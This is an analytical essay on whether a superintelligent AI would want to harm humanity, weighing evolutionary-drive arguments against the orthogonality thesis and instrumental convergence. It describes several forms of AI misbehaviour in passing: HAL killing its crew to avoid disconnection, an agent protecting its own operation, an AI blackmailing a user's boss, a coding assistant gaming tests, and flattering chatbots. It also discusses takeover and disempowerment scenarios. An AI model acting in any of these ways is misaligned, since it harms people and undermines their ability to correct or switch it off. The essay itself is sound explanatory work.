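# Would a superintelligent AI want to destroy humanity? Evolved instincts and trained values

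## What it would mean for an AI to want to harm people

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. None exists yet, but several companies are trying to build one, and researchers disagree about whether it would turn against people. Sceptics often ask why a more intelligent being would bother to harm us. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, that it wouldn't, because the impulse to dominate comes from natural selection, which no AI has been through.

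The dispute is mostly about motive. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on a computer science blog, grants that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but asks whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* expresses the same idea: "It's not intelligence we fear, but desire." The dispute therefore depends largely on what "want" and "goal" mean when applied to a machine.

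### Goals, drives and misalignment

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. Calling a system intelligent in this sense doesn't specify what its goals are.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach another goal, as a person might save money to buy a house. The same goal can be either. Bostrom observes that most people value their own survival at least partly for its own sake, while an AI with no such value might still have a reason to keep running if it had to be around later to reach its final goal.

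An evolved drive is a motive that natural selection built into a species, such as fear of death or desire for status. Drives are easy to confuse with instrumental goals because both can produce similar behaviour. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return. Many adults have this as an instrumental goal because it avoids trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but we wouldn't say that humans have a drive to file their taxes.

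An AI is misaligned when the goals it acts on differ from those its developers intended. Misalignment doesn't imply malice, or even harm. For example, a coding assistant is misaligned if its developers meant it to write software that works, but it aims to write software that passes the tests. The two aims usually lead to the same behavior, so nobody notices the difference.

### Wanting without feelings

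Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people should expect a superintelligence to have goals incompatible with human survival. In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 3*, they explain that by "wants" they mean only that an AI behaves as though it wants things, in that it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change. They treat whether it has anything like human feelings as a separate question and take no position on it.

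An AI wants an outcome, in a thin sense of the word, to the extent that treating it as pursuing that outcome predicts what it does. Someone playing a strong chess program will predict its next move poorly if they imagine a human opponent. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* that it works better to ask which move would make the program most likely to win. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. *The Road to Wanting*, another page of the supplement, compares a thermostat with a wasp, which copes with a much wider range of problems and shows something closer to learning from experience.

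In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an online discussion of Soares's views, one participant objected to this definition by pointing out that a chess program does nothing if its opponent flips the board over or refuses to move. Either the program counts as wanting to win, he argued, in which case we can't infer anything about real-world behaviour from "wanting", or it doesn't, in which case an AI can plan far ahead without wanting anything. The dilemma is less serious if we specify what the wanting covers. The program steers towards checkmate against any defence, but only on the board. A claim about what an AI wants therefore needs a scope, and for the question of harm it matters a great deal whether that scope includes the people who could stop it.

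The other objection is harder to answer. A system that can work out which action would bring about the most of X can usually do the same for Y, so its user can change what it "wants" by changing the request. But arguments about dangerous AI depend on people being unable to control or test what the AI wants, and a tool that adapts to obstacles on request is no evidence of that. One reply in the same discussion was that a language model may have no lasting aim of its own, but does pursue one when combined with software that keeps feeding it the next step of a plan and carries out its answers. That seems right, but it does not show that the combined system would resist a change of aim. Most of the feared scenarios require thin wanting, but thin wanting alone is not enough to produce them.

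Some researchers reserve the word "want" for systems that have something at stake. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, told Quanta Magazine that an AI would need a body before it could care about its own survival. By a body he meant parts, not necessarily in a humanoid shape, that depend on one another and on their surroundings so precariously that the system has a stake in getting things right. Nothing a present-day chatbot writes affects whether it continues to exist. If Di Paolo is right, today's AI wants nothing in this sense, but it could still do damage. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who is doubtful about AI survival instincts, told the magazine that systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if they were "just role-playing".

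### Four routes to harm

An AI could come to harm people out of hostility, rivalry, indifference or obedience, and the motives involved have little in common.

An AI is hostile if harming or dominating people is one of its final goals. The clearest example is the computer in Harlan Ellison's 1967 story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, which hates humanity, kills nearly everyone, and keeps five people alive to torment them.

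Under rivalry, the AI has some other goal, and people are in the way of something it needs, such as resources or control over its own operation. It could harm them without hating them. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, turns on the crew to preserve itself after two astronauts discuss disconnecting it.

An indifferent AI harms people as a side effect, because its goals give it no reason to avoid doing so. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It might replace farmland with factories, and people would starve. The line between indifference and rivalry is not sharp, because the same AI would have opponents if the farmers fought for their land.

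An AI could harm people by obeying orders, without any conflict with the humans who control it. A government could order a fleet of autonomous weapons to wipe out an ethnic minority, and the weapons could obey. Zador and LeCun expect that people will almost certainly turn AI into weapons, leading at worst to a third world war between armies of superintelligent robots, all under human command.

The evolutionary argument applies most directly to hostility. If the love of domination is an evolved drive and an AI has no evolutionary history, the main reason to expect it to enjoy ruling people no longer applies. The argument applies only partly to rivalry, because an AI without a survival instinct might still have instrumental reasons to protect itself. It hardly applies to indifference, which is the lack of a motive, or to obedience, where the motive belongs to the people giving the orders.

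The harm could also vary in severity. An AI would disempower humanity if it left people unable to decide their own future, including whether to correct the AI or switch it off. People might go on living, perhaps in comfort, like animals in a well-run reserve. Killing everyone would also disempower humanity, but an AI could take control without killing everyone, so an argument that it would take control does not by itself show that it would cause human extinction. An AI that loved to dominate would need living subjects, whereas an indifferent one would have no use for them.

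### How natural selection produces motives

Natural selection happens wherever individuals in a population differ, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of those inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Variants that leave more offspring become more common, and small changes add up over thousands of generations. Nobody chooses the result, and the process has no foresight.

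Natural selection spreads motives just as it spreads teeth and fur. Suppose some hares bolt at a moving shadow and others stay to look. Foxes eat more of the hares that stay, so the bolters leave more young, and in time nearly every hare fears moving shadows. An urge to dominate can spread the same way. Red deer stags that drive off their rivals mate with more females, so they father most of the next generation's males.

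Bostrom thinks we could guess some of an intelligent alien's motives just from knowing that it evolved. It might well care about food, injury, predators and protecting its offspring, and if it belonged to a social species, it might also be loyal to its group and resent free-riders. He argues that an artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

Biologists tend to explain natural selection in terms of genes and the individuals that carry them, though popular accounts often say it serves the survival of the species. A trait can spread without benefiting the species, as with the fighting in which stags injure one another. Selection gives animals hunger, fear, lust and attachment rather than the goal of leaving descendants. These drives tended to lead to descendants in the conditions the animals' ancestors lived in. People who use contraception still have these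 drives, but they can have sex without conceiving.

### How developers make a language model

Current chatbots run on large language models. A large language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for each word (strictly, each word fragment) that might come next. The parameters start out random, so the predictions are useless at first.

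The first stage of training is pretraining. A program shows the model a passage, mostly of human writing, and compares the model's predictions with the word that actually follows. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. This is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The program then calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the penalty, and shifts each one slightly that way. Over an enormous number of repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts and something of how people argue, flatter and threaten, because all of this helps with prediction. At this stage it has no settled character and will continue threatening text as readily as friendly text.

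Developers next train the model to act as an assistant. They collect conversations with the kind of replies they want from the assistant, and train the model to predict those replies. Then human raters, or another model using written principles, compare different answers to the same request, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer.

Reinforcement learning on tasks usually follows. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as fixing a bug in a program, and an automatic check scores each one. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Researchers call the score a reward, but it is a number that determines how the model's parameters change, not a treat the model receives. The method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined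 or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review.

Training resembles natural selection in that both keep what works, whatever motive or habit lies behind it, but they use different criteria. Natural selection kept the drives that got animals such as hares as far as breeding. Developers chose to train models to predict text, please raters and pass tests, and none of these criteria directly requires a model to outlive or outbreed its rivals. But humans, who did evolve, wrote most of the text that the model learned to predict, and their fears and ambitions appear throughout it.

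After this training, models can act as agents, which carry out a series of steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. But Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to show that agents reach 80% success only on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with 4 hours for the model Claude Mythos Preview on the benchmark of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Models' judgement lags further behind. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

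## The argument that the drive to dominate comes from evolution

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the argument its best-known form four years before Zador and LeCun, when the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015) argues that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto the idea of intelligence. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. He argues that the goal itself has to come from somewhere else, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He traces history's despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in the brains of one species of primate.

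Pinker developed the point in *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science. He compares the fear that robots will rule us to a fear that jet planes will carry off our cattle because they fly better than eagles. He argues that human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because it evolved through natural selection, which is competitive, and that these goals are stronger in some people than in others. A designed mind could have different goals. His example is the shmoo, a cartoon creature that uses its ingenuity to barbecue itself for humans to eat.

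Zador and LeCun make the same case in Scientific American with more biology. They treat intelligence as an adaptation like horns or claws, which doesn't by itself create a wish to dominate. They think people link intelligence with dominance because our ancestors were violent primates among whom intelligence helped to win rank and mates. If we had evolved from elephants or orangutans, we might associate intelligence with cooperation instead. AI systems never needed a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

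The social psychologist Roy Baumeister went further in another answer to the Edge question, *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous* (Baumeister, 2015). He holds that a computer doesn't care about anything, including its own survival. If computers did want to last, he adds, they would probably direct their anger at the computer industry, because newer and better computers make them obsolete.

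Pinker mostly argues that intelligence can exist without a wish to dominate, since no law turns every intelligent agent into a conquistador. Zador and LeCun go further and predict that a sentient AI would not want to take over the world. An AI with no wish to dominate may well be possible, but we can't infer from that how likely developers are to end up with one.

### Heylighen on where values come from

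*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the fullest biological version of the argument. It begins with an organism's need to maintain itself in order to exist, which is older than competition. A river does nothing about a drought, but a thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water. Living things continually rebuild their own parts out of food and energy, a process that biologists call autopoiesis (Greek for "self-production"), and they die if it stops. Heylighen, who works at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, traces the origin of value to the difference between conditions that help this process and conditions that threaten it.

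Natural selection then produced mechanisms that detect the difference early. An animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such a mechanism a vicarious selector, because it acts in place of natural selection, eliminating the bad action instead of the animal. Even bacteria have a simple version, changing direction if the concentration of food falls as they swim. In animals with more complex brains, later selectors work on top of earlier ones. Pain makes an animal pull back from thorns, and an animal that can imagine the pain avoids the bush.

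The drive to dominate appeared late in evolution. Organisms that needed the same resources had to compete for them, so selection favoured those that acquired as much as possible and kept others away. Group-living animals formed hierarchies in which the strongest ate first. Heylighen thinks the instinct to dominate also explains why people compete for wealth and status, and why coups have been so common.

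Heylighen argues that an AI system lacks even the starting point for a drive to dominate. It doesn't produce its own components, and it stops if the power fails, because maintaining the supply is the job of the data centre's staff and equipment. Its output is for people, and its goals come from their requests. Heylighen accepts that AI has been through a kind of selection, both in training and in the market. But this process selects for usefulness to people, so he expects AI to be submissive rather than domineering. He worries more about flattery, and reports that chatbots that confirm their users' delusions have already driven some people to psychosis or suicide.

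The contrast with organisms is real, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Heylighen draws. A model that answers questions does nothing about a power cut, whereas an AI agent tasked with keeping a website online might well move the site and itself to another data centre, because the task required it. Heylighen would say, correctly, that the goal still came from a user, but the agent would have an instrumental reason to protect its own operation.

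### The argument in four premises

The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Intelligence supplies the means to reach goals, not the goals themselves.
2. The drives for survival and dominance come from natural selection.
3. Natural selection did not make AI.
4. Only such drives would lead an AI to harm humanity of its own accord.

Therefore, an AI will not harm humanity of its own accord, however intelligent it is.

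The phrase "of its own accord" excludes harm that people order an AI to do. Zador and LeCun regard such harm as a serious danger, while Pinker thinks an evil genius with a robot army is possible in theory but too unlikely to be a priority.

People who make this argument usually state the first three premises and leave out the fourth. Zador and LeCun, for example, conclude directly from AI's lack of a survival instinct that we are unlikely to end up under the thumbs of "digital masters". But the conclusion doesn't follow without premise 4. Sharks injure swimmers because they hunt, but motorboats also injure swimmers without hunting. Premises 1 to 3 remove only one motive for harm, so people making the argument still have to show that there are no others.

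Premise 2 also has a weaker and a stronger reading. The weaker is that animals got these drives from natural selection, and the stronger is that nothing else could produce them. The argument needs the stronger reading, because otherwise an AI might acquire a wish to dominate in some other way, perhaps by learning to imitate people who have one. Biology can support the weaker reading, but we can't learn from studies of animals what training does to a language model.

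### Hawks, doves and the price of fighting

John Maynard Smith and George Price developed the Hawk-Dove game, a simple model of how natural selection sets the level of aggression. According to *The effects of herding and dispersal behaviour on the evolution of cooperation*, the game is an attempt to explain why animals such as red deer occasionally use violence in contests over valuable resources.

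Two animals meet over a prize worth *V*, measured in extra offspring. A hawk fights for it and a dove gives way. If a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets *V* and the dove gets nothing. Two doves share the prize and get *V*/2 each. Two hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning *V* or suffering an injury that reduces its offspring by *C*, so on average each gets (*V* − *C*)/2.

Suppose the prize is worth 2 and an injury costs 6. The average payoffs are then:

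| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | −2 | 2 |
| Dove gets | 0 | 1 |

Let *p* be the share of hawks in the population. A hawk meets another hawk with probability *p* and a dove with probability 1 − *p*, so its average payoff is −2*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − 4*p*. A dove's average payoff is 1 − *p*. When a tenth of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 1.6 and a dove 0.9, so hawks leave more offspring and become more common. When six in ten are hawks, a hawk averages −0.4 and a dove 0.4, so the hawks' share falls. The payoffs are equal when 2 − 4*p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 1/3.

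If *V* is the value of the prize and *C* is the harm from an injury, the same calculation shows that the stable share of hawks is *V*/*C* when *C* is greater than *V*. Otherwise, hawks take over completely. In the stable mixture, some animals may always fight while others never do, or every animal may fight some of the time. *Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy* describes the second version, where each player chooses hawk with probability *V*/*C*.

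Simulated populations behave the same way. In *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies*, the prize was worth 6. Hawks settled at 43% of a freely mixing population when an injury meant a loss of 14, and at 75% when it meant a loss of 8. The formula failed only where it predicted more than 90% hawks. In those cases the few remaining doves died out by chance, and the hawks then went extinct because they lost more on average than they gained from fighting each other.

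The share of hawks depends only on the prize and the cost of injury, so it would stay at a third if the animals became cleverer. If the cost of injury rose from 6 to 20, the share would fall to a tenth. The share also doesn't depend on what is best for the group. Everyone would average 1 in a population of doves, but at the stable mixture everyone averages only 2/3. A larger prize can lower the average further, as *Rapid environmental change in games* points out. With a prize of 5 instead of 2 and a cost of injury of 6, five-sixths of the population would be hawks, and the average payoff would drop to about 0.42.

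So the game supports premise 2 on its weaker reading. Selection spreads aggression where it helps animals reproduce, and a species could be very intelligent and quite peaceful if fights badly harmed the fighters and won them little.

It is less reassuring about AI, though. The payoffs would matter just as much to an agent that had never evolved, as long as it wanted the prize and could work out its chances. Ability also matters when the contestants are unequal, as in the version studied in *Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy*, where the stronger player is more likely to win. With our numbers, a player that wins a fraction *w* of its fights gets 2*w* − 6(1 − *w*) on average from fighting a hawk, which is better than giving way if it wins more than three-quarters of the time. Intelligence could therefore reduce an agent's expected losses from fighting,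 even if it didn't make the agent want to fight.

### Elephants, orangutans and testosterone

To support their case, Zador and LeCun cite female Asian elephants, which they say live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. There is good evidence for the claim about hierarchies. de Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer (2017), in *Fission-fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants*, compared wild females with African savannah elephants, among whom older females dominate younger ones. Younger females dominated older ones more often among the Asian elephants, whose hierarchies were weak and didn't form a clear ranking. But de Silva and colleagues attributed the difference to resources, which affect how readily groups split up and rejoin, rather than to a more cooperative kind of mind.

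A later study, *Do food distribution and competitor density affect agonistic behaviour* (Gautam and Vidya, 2023), found much more conflict in the same species. Gautam and Vidya watched female Asian elephants on a grassland in southern India that appears each dry season as the water behind a dam recedes. Females often clashed with members of their own clan, and more often with females from other clans. Researchers had earlier followed three clans in a neighbouring forest for three years and seen only one clash between clans. Gautam and Vidya attributed the difference mainly to the grassland's rich food and crowding. "Tightly cooperative" is also a strange description of these groups, because they averaged between two and three adult females and could change membership within hours.

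Zador and LeCun's example of a clever but peaceful species therefore doesn't quite work as they intended. Female Asian elephants fight more when there is something worth fighting over, much as the Hawk-Dove game predicts. They fight more in grassland than in forest, and nobody supposes that the grassland elephants are more intelligent.

Zador and LeCun write that male elephants frequently fight for dominance. In the wild, however, *Social Behavior and Group Formation in Male Asian Elephants (Elephas maximus)* recorded an average of 0.09 aggressive events an hour, or about one every eleven hours. Aggression towards other elephants was infrequent even during musth, a recurring surge in a male's testosterone, and the researchers suggest that musth may help males avoid damaging fights. Males may still be more aggressive than females. In *Males have more aggressive and less sociable personalities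 than females*, semi-captive males were rated more aggressive on average, although individuals varied as much within one sex as within the other.

With orangutans, Zador and LeCun make the opposite mistake and understate male violence. They write that competing males "occasionally" fight over females, but at Gunung Palung in Borneo, 81% of the males whom researchers had followed for at least five days had wounds from other orangutans, according to *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk*. There is better support for their claim that females don't seek dominance. Females did attack one another in *Conflict resolution in socially housed Sumatran orangutans (Pongo abelii)*, mostly for no reason that observers could see, but the overall rate of aggression was low. These orangutans were also captive and lived in close company, which wild orangutans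 mostly avoid.

Zador and LeCun conclude from such cases that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence. Two species can't establish a correlation, and experiments on men give only moderate support for the hormone's role. *Anabolic-androgenic steroid administration increases self-reported aggression in healthy males*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, found the effect its title describes, but several of the trials found none, including one that gave 114 men a single dose of testosterone gel or a placebo.

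The dose seems to matter a lot. The review *The Role of Testosterone in the Elderly* describes a trial in which 600 mg a week for six weeks made men with normal hormone levels more aggressive. In another, 200 mg a week given to men with low testosterone reduced their anger and didn't increase aggression. Even at high doses the change can be small. *Effects of testosterone enanthate on aggression, risk-taking, competition, mood* cites a study in which 240 mg a day of a related steroid produced a "significant but subtle" rise in irritability and hostility. These trials also measured mood and aggression, which are not the same as wanting to rule, since a politician can be very ambitious without being irritable.

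Zador and LeCun add, without a citation, that people who seek power are rarely the smartest among us. This may be true, but it seems to conflict with their own statement that intelligence was key to social dominance among our ancestors. It is also weak evidence about superintelligence, because people differ in intelligence much less from each other than they would from a superintelligence. And the link between wanting power and being intelligent matters less if greater intelligence would make power much easier to get.

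Pinker also finds it telling that few people who warn about AI imagine that it might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate civilisation or kill innocent people. Comparing the sexes does show that greater violence need not come from greater intelligence, since men commit the great majority of murders and nobody explains this by saying that men are cleverer. But "no desire" is too strong if it means that females don't care about rank. Female gorillas have very stable hierarchies, and *Risk-taking incentives predict aggression heuristics in female gorillas* found that most of their aggression was directed at lower-ranking females, apparently to reinforce the aggressors' status. About 42% was directed at higher-ranking females, which the paper links to circumstances that made risks worth taking.

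This evidence is about gorillas, not women, so it is only a reason not to assume that females in general lack such motives. The bigger difficulty is that women evolved too, so their example shows that natural selection can produce intelligent minds with less appetite for violence, but not what training will produce. Shermer (2017) retold Pinker's remark in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* as a claim that the female outcome is "equally possible". Pinker gave no such odds, and there is no biological basis for them.

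Despite these errors, the argument shows that it is a mistake to infer from an AI's intelligence alone that it will be malicious or want to rule, because aggression in animals varies with sex, food, crowding and how harmful an injury would be, sometimes within a single species.

### Harm without an evolved drive

Premise 4 rules out any other reason an AI might have to harm people. Pinker comes closest to arguing for it. In his Edge answer, he considers an AI so good at pursuing one of its programmed goals, such as commandeering energy, that it overrides others, such as human safety. He replies that engineers will build in safeguards, as they did for table saws and cars, and that AI is progressing slowly enough for mistakes to be corrected along the way.

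Pinker's essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, adds that such scenarios are self-refuting. In one of them, people tell an AI to maintain the water level behind a dam, and it floods a town. Pinker says this assumes that engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI would foolishly give it control without testing it, and that an AI clever enough to rewire brains would misunderstand an ordinary instruction. He considers understanding what a speaker intends to be part of intelligence.

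The point about testing is reasonable, but it concerns whether people would prevent the harm, not whether the AI would have a motive to cause it. It was also based on the AI of the time, which Pinker described as limited to problems that needed no abstract reasoning, and AI is no longer limited in that way.

Pinker's point about understanding conflicts with his first premise, that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If that is so, knowing what people want is not the same as wanting it too. A con artist understands his victim's wishes without sharing them. Pinker could rightly answer that an AI whose goal was to carry out people's intentions would never flood the town. But that AI would be safe because of its goal, and intelligence doesn't guarantee that an AI will have the right goal.

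Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, an online discussion, complained that Pinker kept arguing against an "alpha-male lust for domination" that his opponents' case doesn't rely on. Their concern was instrumental convergence, the claim that a few goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, help achieve nearly any final goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised the same objection with LeCun in a public exchange in 2019. If the objection is right, premise 4 is false, because an AI could seek power without a drive to dominate. An indifferent AI is another counterexample, since it could harm people without seeking power over them.

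Heylighen himself describes a small case of this. An AI trying to help a user who is about to lose his job might dig up incriminating information about the boss and use it for blackmail. It would do this to help the user, without any rivalry with the boss or wish for status. Heylighen expects developers to prevent such obvious wrongs with guardrails, meaning training that makes a model refuse unethical actions, although he accepts that people can sometimes get around them. But guardrails would be unnecessary if only evolved drives led to harm. He also argues against instrumental convergence on the grounds that no agent could compute all the obstacles to its goal and the ways to remove them. But an agent could do damage after noticing just one obstacle, such as the person about to switch it off.

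There are also objections to premise 3. Natural selection did not make today's AI, but it could act on future systems if they copied themselves with variations and some copies spread better than others. Heylighen makes an exception for such systems. He warns that agents that needed electricity to reproduce might compete with people for it, so it is probably unwise to let AI agents replicate. In support of his general view, he cites the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, who have examined how far natural selection applies to AI.

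One objection to premise 2, on the stronger reading, is that a model may pick up evolved motives indirectly, from the human writing it learns to predict. Heylighen expects a model to inherit mostly good values this way, because most published writing condemns murder and theft. But if training on human writing can pass on decency, it can presumably pass on worse traits too.

Another objection is that even if an AI would have no evolved drives, this is not reassuring. Natural selection gave us sympathy and love for our children as well as aggression, and an AI without our aggression might lack these too. Premise 4 depends on the assumption that a mind with no evolved drives would leave people alone, but such a mind might have no reason to care what happens to them.

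The sceptics disagree about premise 1, that intelligence is separate from goals. Pinker, Zador and LeCun all rely on it, but Heylighen denies that it holds for language models, because he thinks they learn knowledge and values together from the same texts. Many people who fear superintelligence also accept premise 1, but they argue that if intelligence doesn't bring bad goals with it, it doesn't bring good ones either.

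## Whether any goal can go with any level of intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, after orthogonal lines, which meet at right angles. He pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, on which nearly every point represents a mind that could exist.

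The words "more or less" leave room for exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Nobody can achieve a contradictory goal, however clever they are. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia article by Yudkowsky, gives the example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

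### Possible, independent or random

People often confuse the thesis with two stronger claims. One is that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, so knowing how intelligent a mind is wouldn't help us predict what it wants. The other is that the AIs people build will have random goals.

First names show the difference. A person of any height can be called Susan, but height and name aren't independent, because most Susans are women and women are shorter than men on average. And although parents could call a baby almost anything, they don't pick the name at random.

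Bostrom defends only the claim about what is possible. He adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard in practice. He also thinks we can often predict what an AI will want. An AI with competent designers will want what they meant it to want, and a digital copy of someone's brain may inherit that person's motives. Some instrumental goals are also useful whatever the final goal is. He could hardly make such predictions if he thought an AI's goals would be random.

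People easily slip from the modest claim to a bolder one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a "switcheroo" and argues that it exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. Bostrom goes beyond the thesis in his own paper when he writes that an AI that only wanted to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. This is a claim about how hard each AI would be to build, and it was more plausible in 2012, when people tended to imagine programmers writing a goal into the code. Developers train language models instead, and they would probably struggle to produce one that cared only about sand.

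### One planner with three goals

A small example makes it plausible that any goal could go with any level of intelligence. Suppose a computer program has to choose how to run a metal workshop's machine today. A standard run always produces 1,000 paperclips and 100 surgical needles. A fast run produces 2,000 paperclips and no needles, but has a 20% chance of jamming the machine and producing nothing. A careful run produces 200 paperclips and 300 needles, with a 10% chance of a jam.

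The planner predicts the possible outcomes of each option and their probabilities. It then scores each outcome with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number according to how well the outcome serves the goal. Finally, it picks the option with the highest expected utility. For an option *a*, this is the sum of *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*) over all outcomes *o*, where *P* is the probability and *U* the utility.

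| | Expected paperclips | Expected needles | Chance of no jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | 1,000 | 100 | 100% |
| Fast run | 1,600 | 0 | 80% |
| Careful run | 180 | 270 | 90% |

If utility is the number of paperclips, the planner chooses the fast run. If utility is the number of needles, it chooses the careful run. If utility depends only on avoiding a jam, it chooses the standard run. We changed one line of the program each time and left the predictions and arithmetic the same, so the planner was equally competent with all three goals.

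We can also improve the planner without changing its goal. Suppose a better forecast shows that the fast run actually jams 60% of the time. The fast run's expected output is then only 800 paperclips, so a planner whose goal is to make paperclips will switch to the standard run. The planner has become better at pursuing the same goal.

The example generalises because, as Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. The rule determines which means an agent chooses, given its ends. But our planner is given its options and probabilities. An agent in the real world would have to work out which of countless possible actions were worth considering, and some critics think it would need the right values to do that.

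### The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip maximiser, which Tarsney traces to a 2003 paper by Bostrom, is an imagined superintelligence that would turn the whole world into paperclips if it could. Most people's first reaction is that anything so clever would notice how stupid the goal was, though few would object to the idea of a workshop program that prefers paperclips to needles.

Arbital answers with a story about aliens who credibly offer us a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We could easily work out how to make a great many. We would do research, build factories and remember to eat, because all of that would help. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical questions, and there is no obvious reason why it should be worse at answering them. The goal would seem stupid to us, but the agent wouldn't judge it by our standards.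 It needn't even believe that human life is worthless, because it would compare actions only by how many paperclips they lead to.

The story does depend on people who want the money. They have many human motives, and paperclips are only a means to satisfy them. The story therefore shows that minds like ours could pursue paperclips very intelligently, but it takes further argument to show that a mind with no other motive could do the same.

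### An argument for both sides

The orthogonality thesis supports Pinker and LeCun's claim that intelligence does not bring malice, and also Bostrom's claim that it does not bring benevolence. According to Arbital, the thesis implies that people could build a kind AI, but that if they tried and failed, the AI would not become kind by itself.

So the thesis is a reason to doubt anyone who says that a superintelligence is bound to be cruel, or bound to be wise and gentle. But we can't use it to determine what an AI will want, or to estimate how likely either outcome is.

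In Tarsney's reconstruction of the case for catastrophic risk, the orthogonality thesis implies only that we can't rely on a system's intelligence to make it care about human welfare or dislike power. The case also requires that power is useful for most goals, that developers can't be confident they have trained the desire for it out of a system, and that a superhuman system seeking power would be disastrous. Tarsney isn't sure that aligning AI will be hard. Pinker could fully accept the orthogonality thesis and still reject any of the case's other claims.

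### Hume, Armstrong and the space of minds

The philosophical case for the thesis goes back to David Hume, who held in the eighteenth century that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Believing that it is sunny won't get you out of the house unless you also want to be in the sun. Hume thought it wasn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. If he was right, an AI could learn every fact without acquiring a new final goal.

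Bostrom tries to avoid depending on Hume's theory of motivation, which philosophers still dispute. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an AI might have desires strong enough to override them. Or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. It might also be so alien that it had nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire, yet still steer effectively towards some outcome.

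Another argument for the thesis is that the space of possible minds is very large. Human minds are so alike that they occupy only a tiny region of it, and it would be surprising if no mind in the rest of the space wanted paperclips. But this seems to prove too much, since by the same reasoning some very intelligent mind must believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital raises this difficulty and accepts that the size of the space supports only a very weak form of the thesis. The two cases do differ, because a planner with false beliefs about arithmetic would make other mistakes, such as ordering the wrong amount of wire, while a planner that wanted paperclips need not.

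In *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* (2013), the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in three steps. He first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal can exist, both in theory and as physical machines. He then argues that if humans can build AI of human-level intelligence, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. Finally, he extends this claim to any superintelligence that humans could build, directly or through other machines.

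Armstrong's theoretical example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that would need far more computing power than any real machine could have. But AIXI is a poor example of a mind that can have any goal. Arbital notes that a version with limited computing time can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that it would be hard to make it care about something like creating diamonds. Armstrong's second step matters more because it is about what people could build. That step is plausible for an AI with a separate utility function, like the workshop planner, but less obvious for a system that learns its goals and skills in the same training.

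### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

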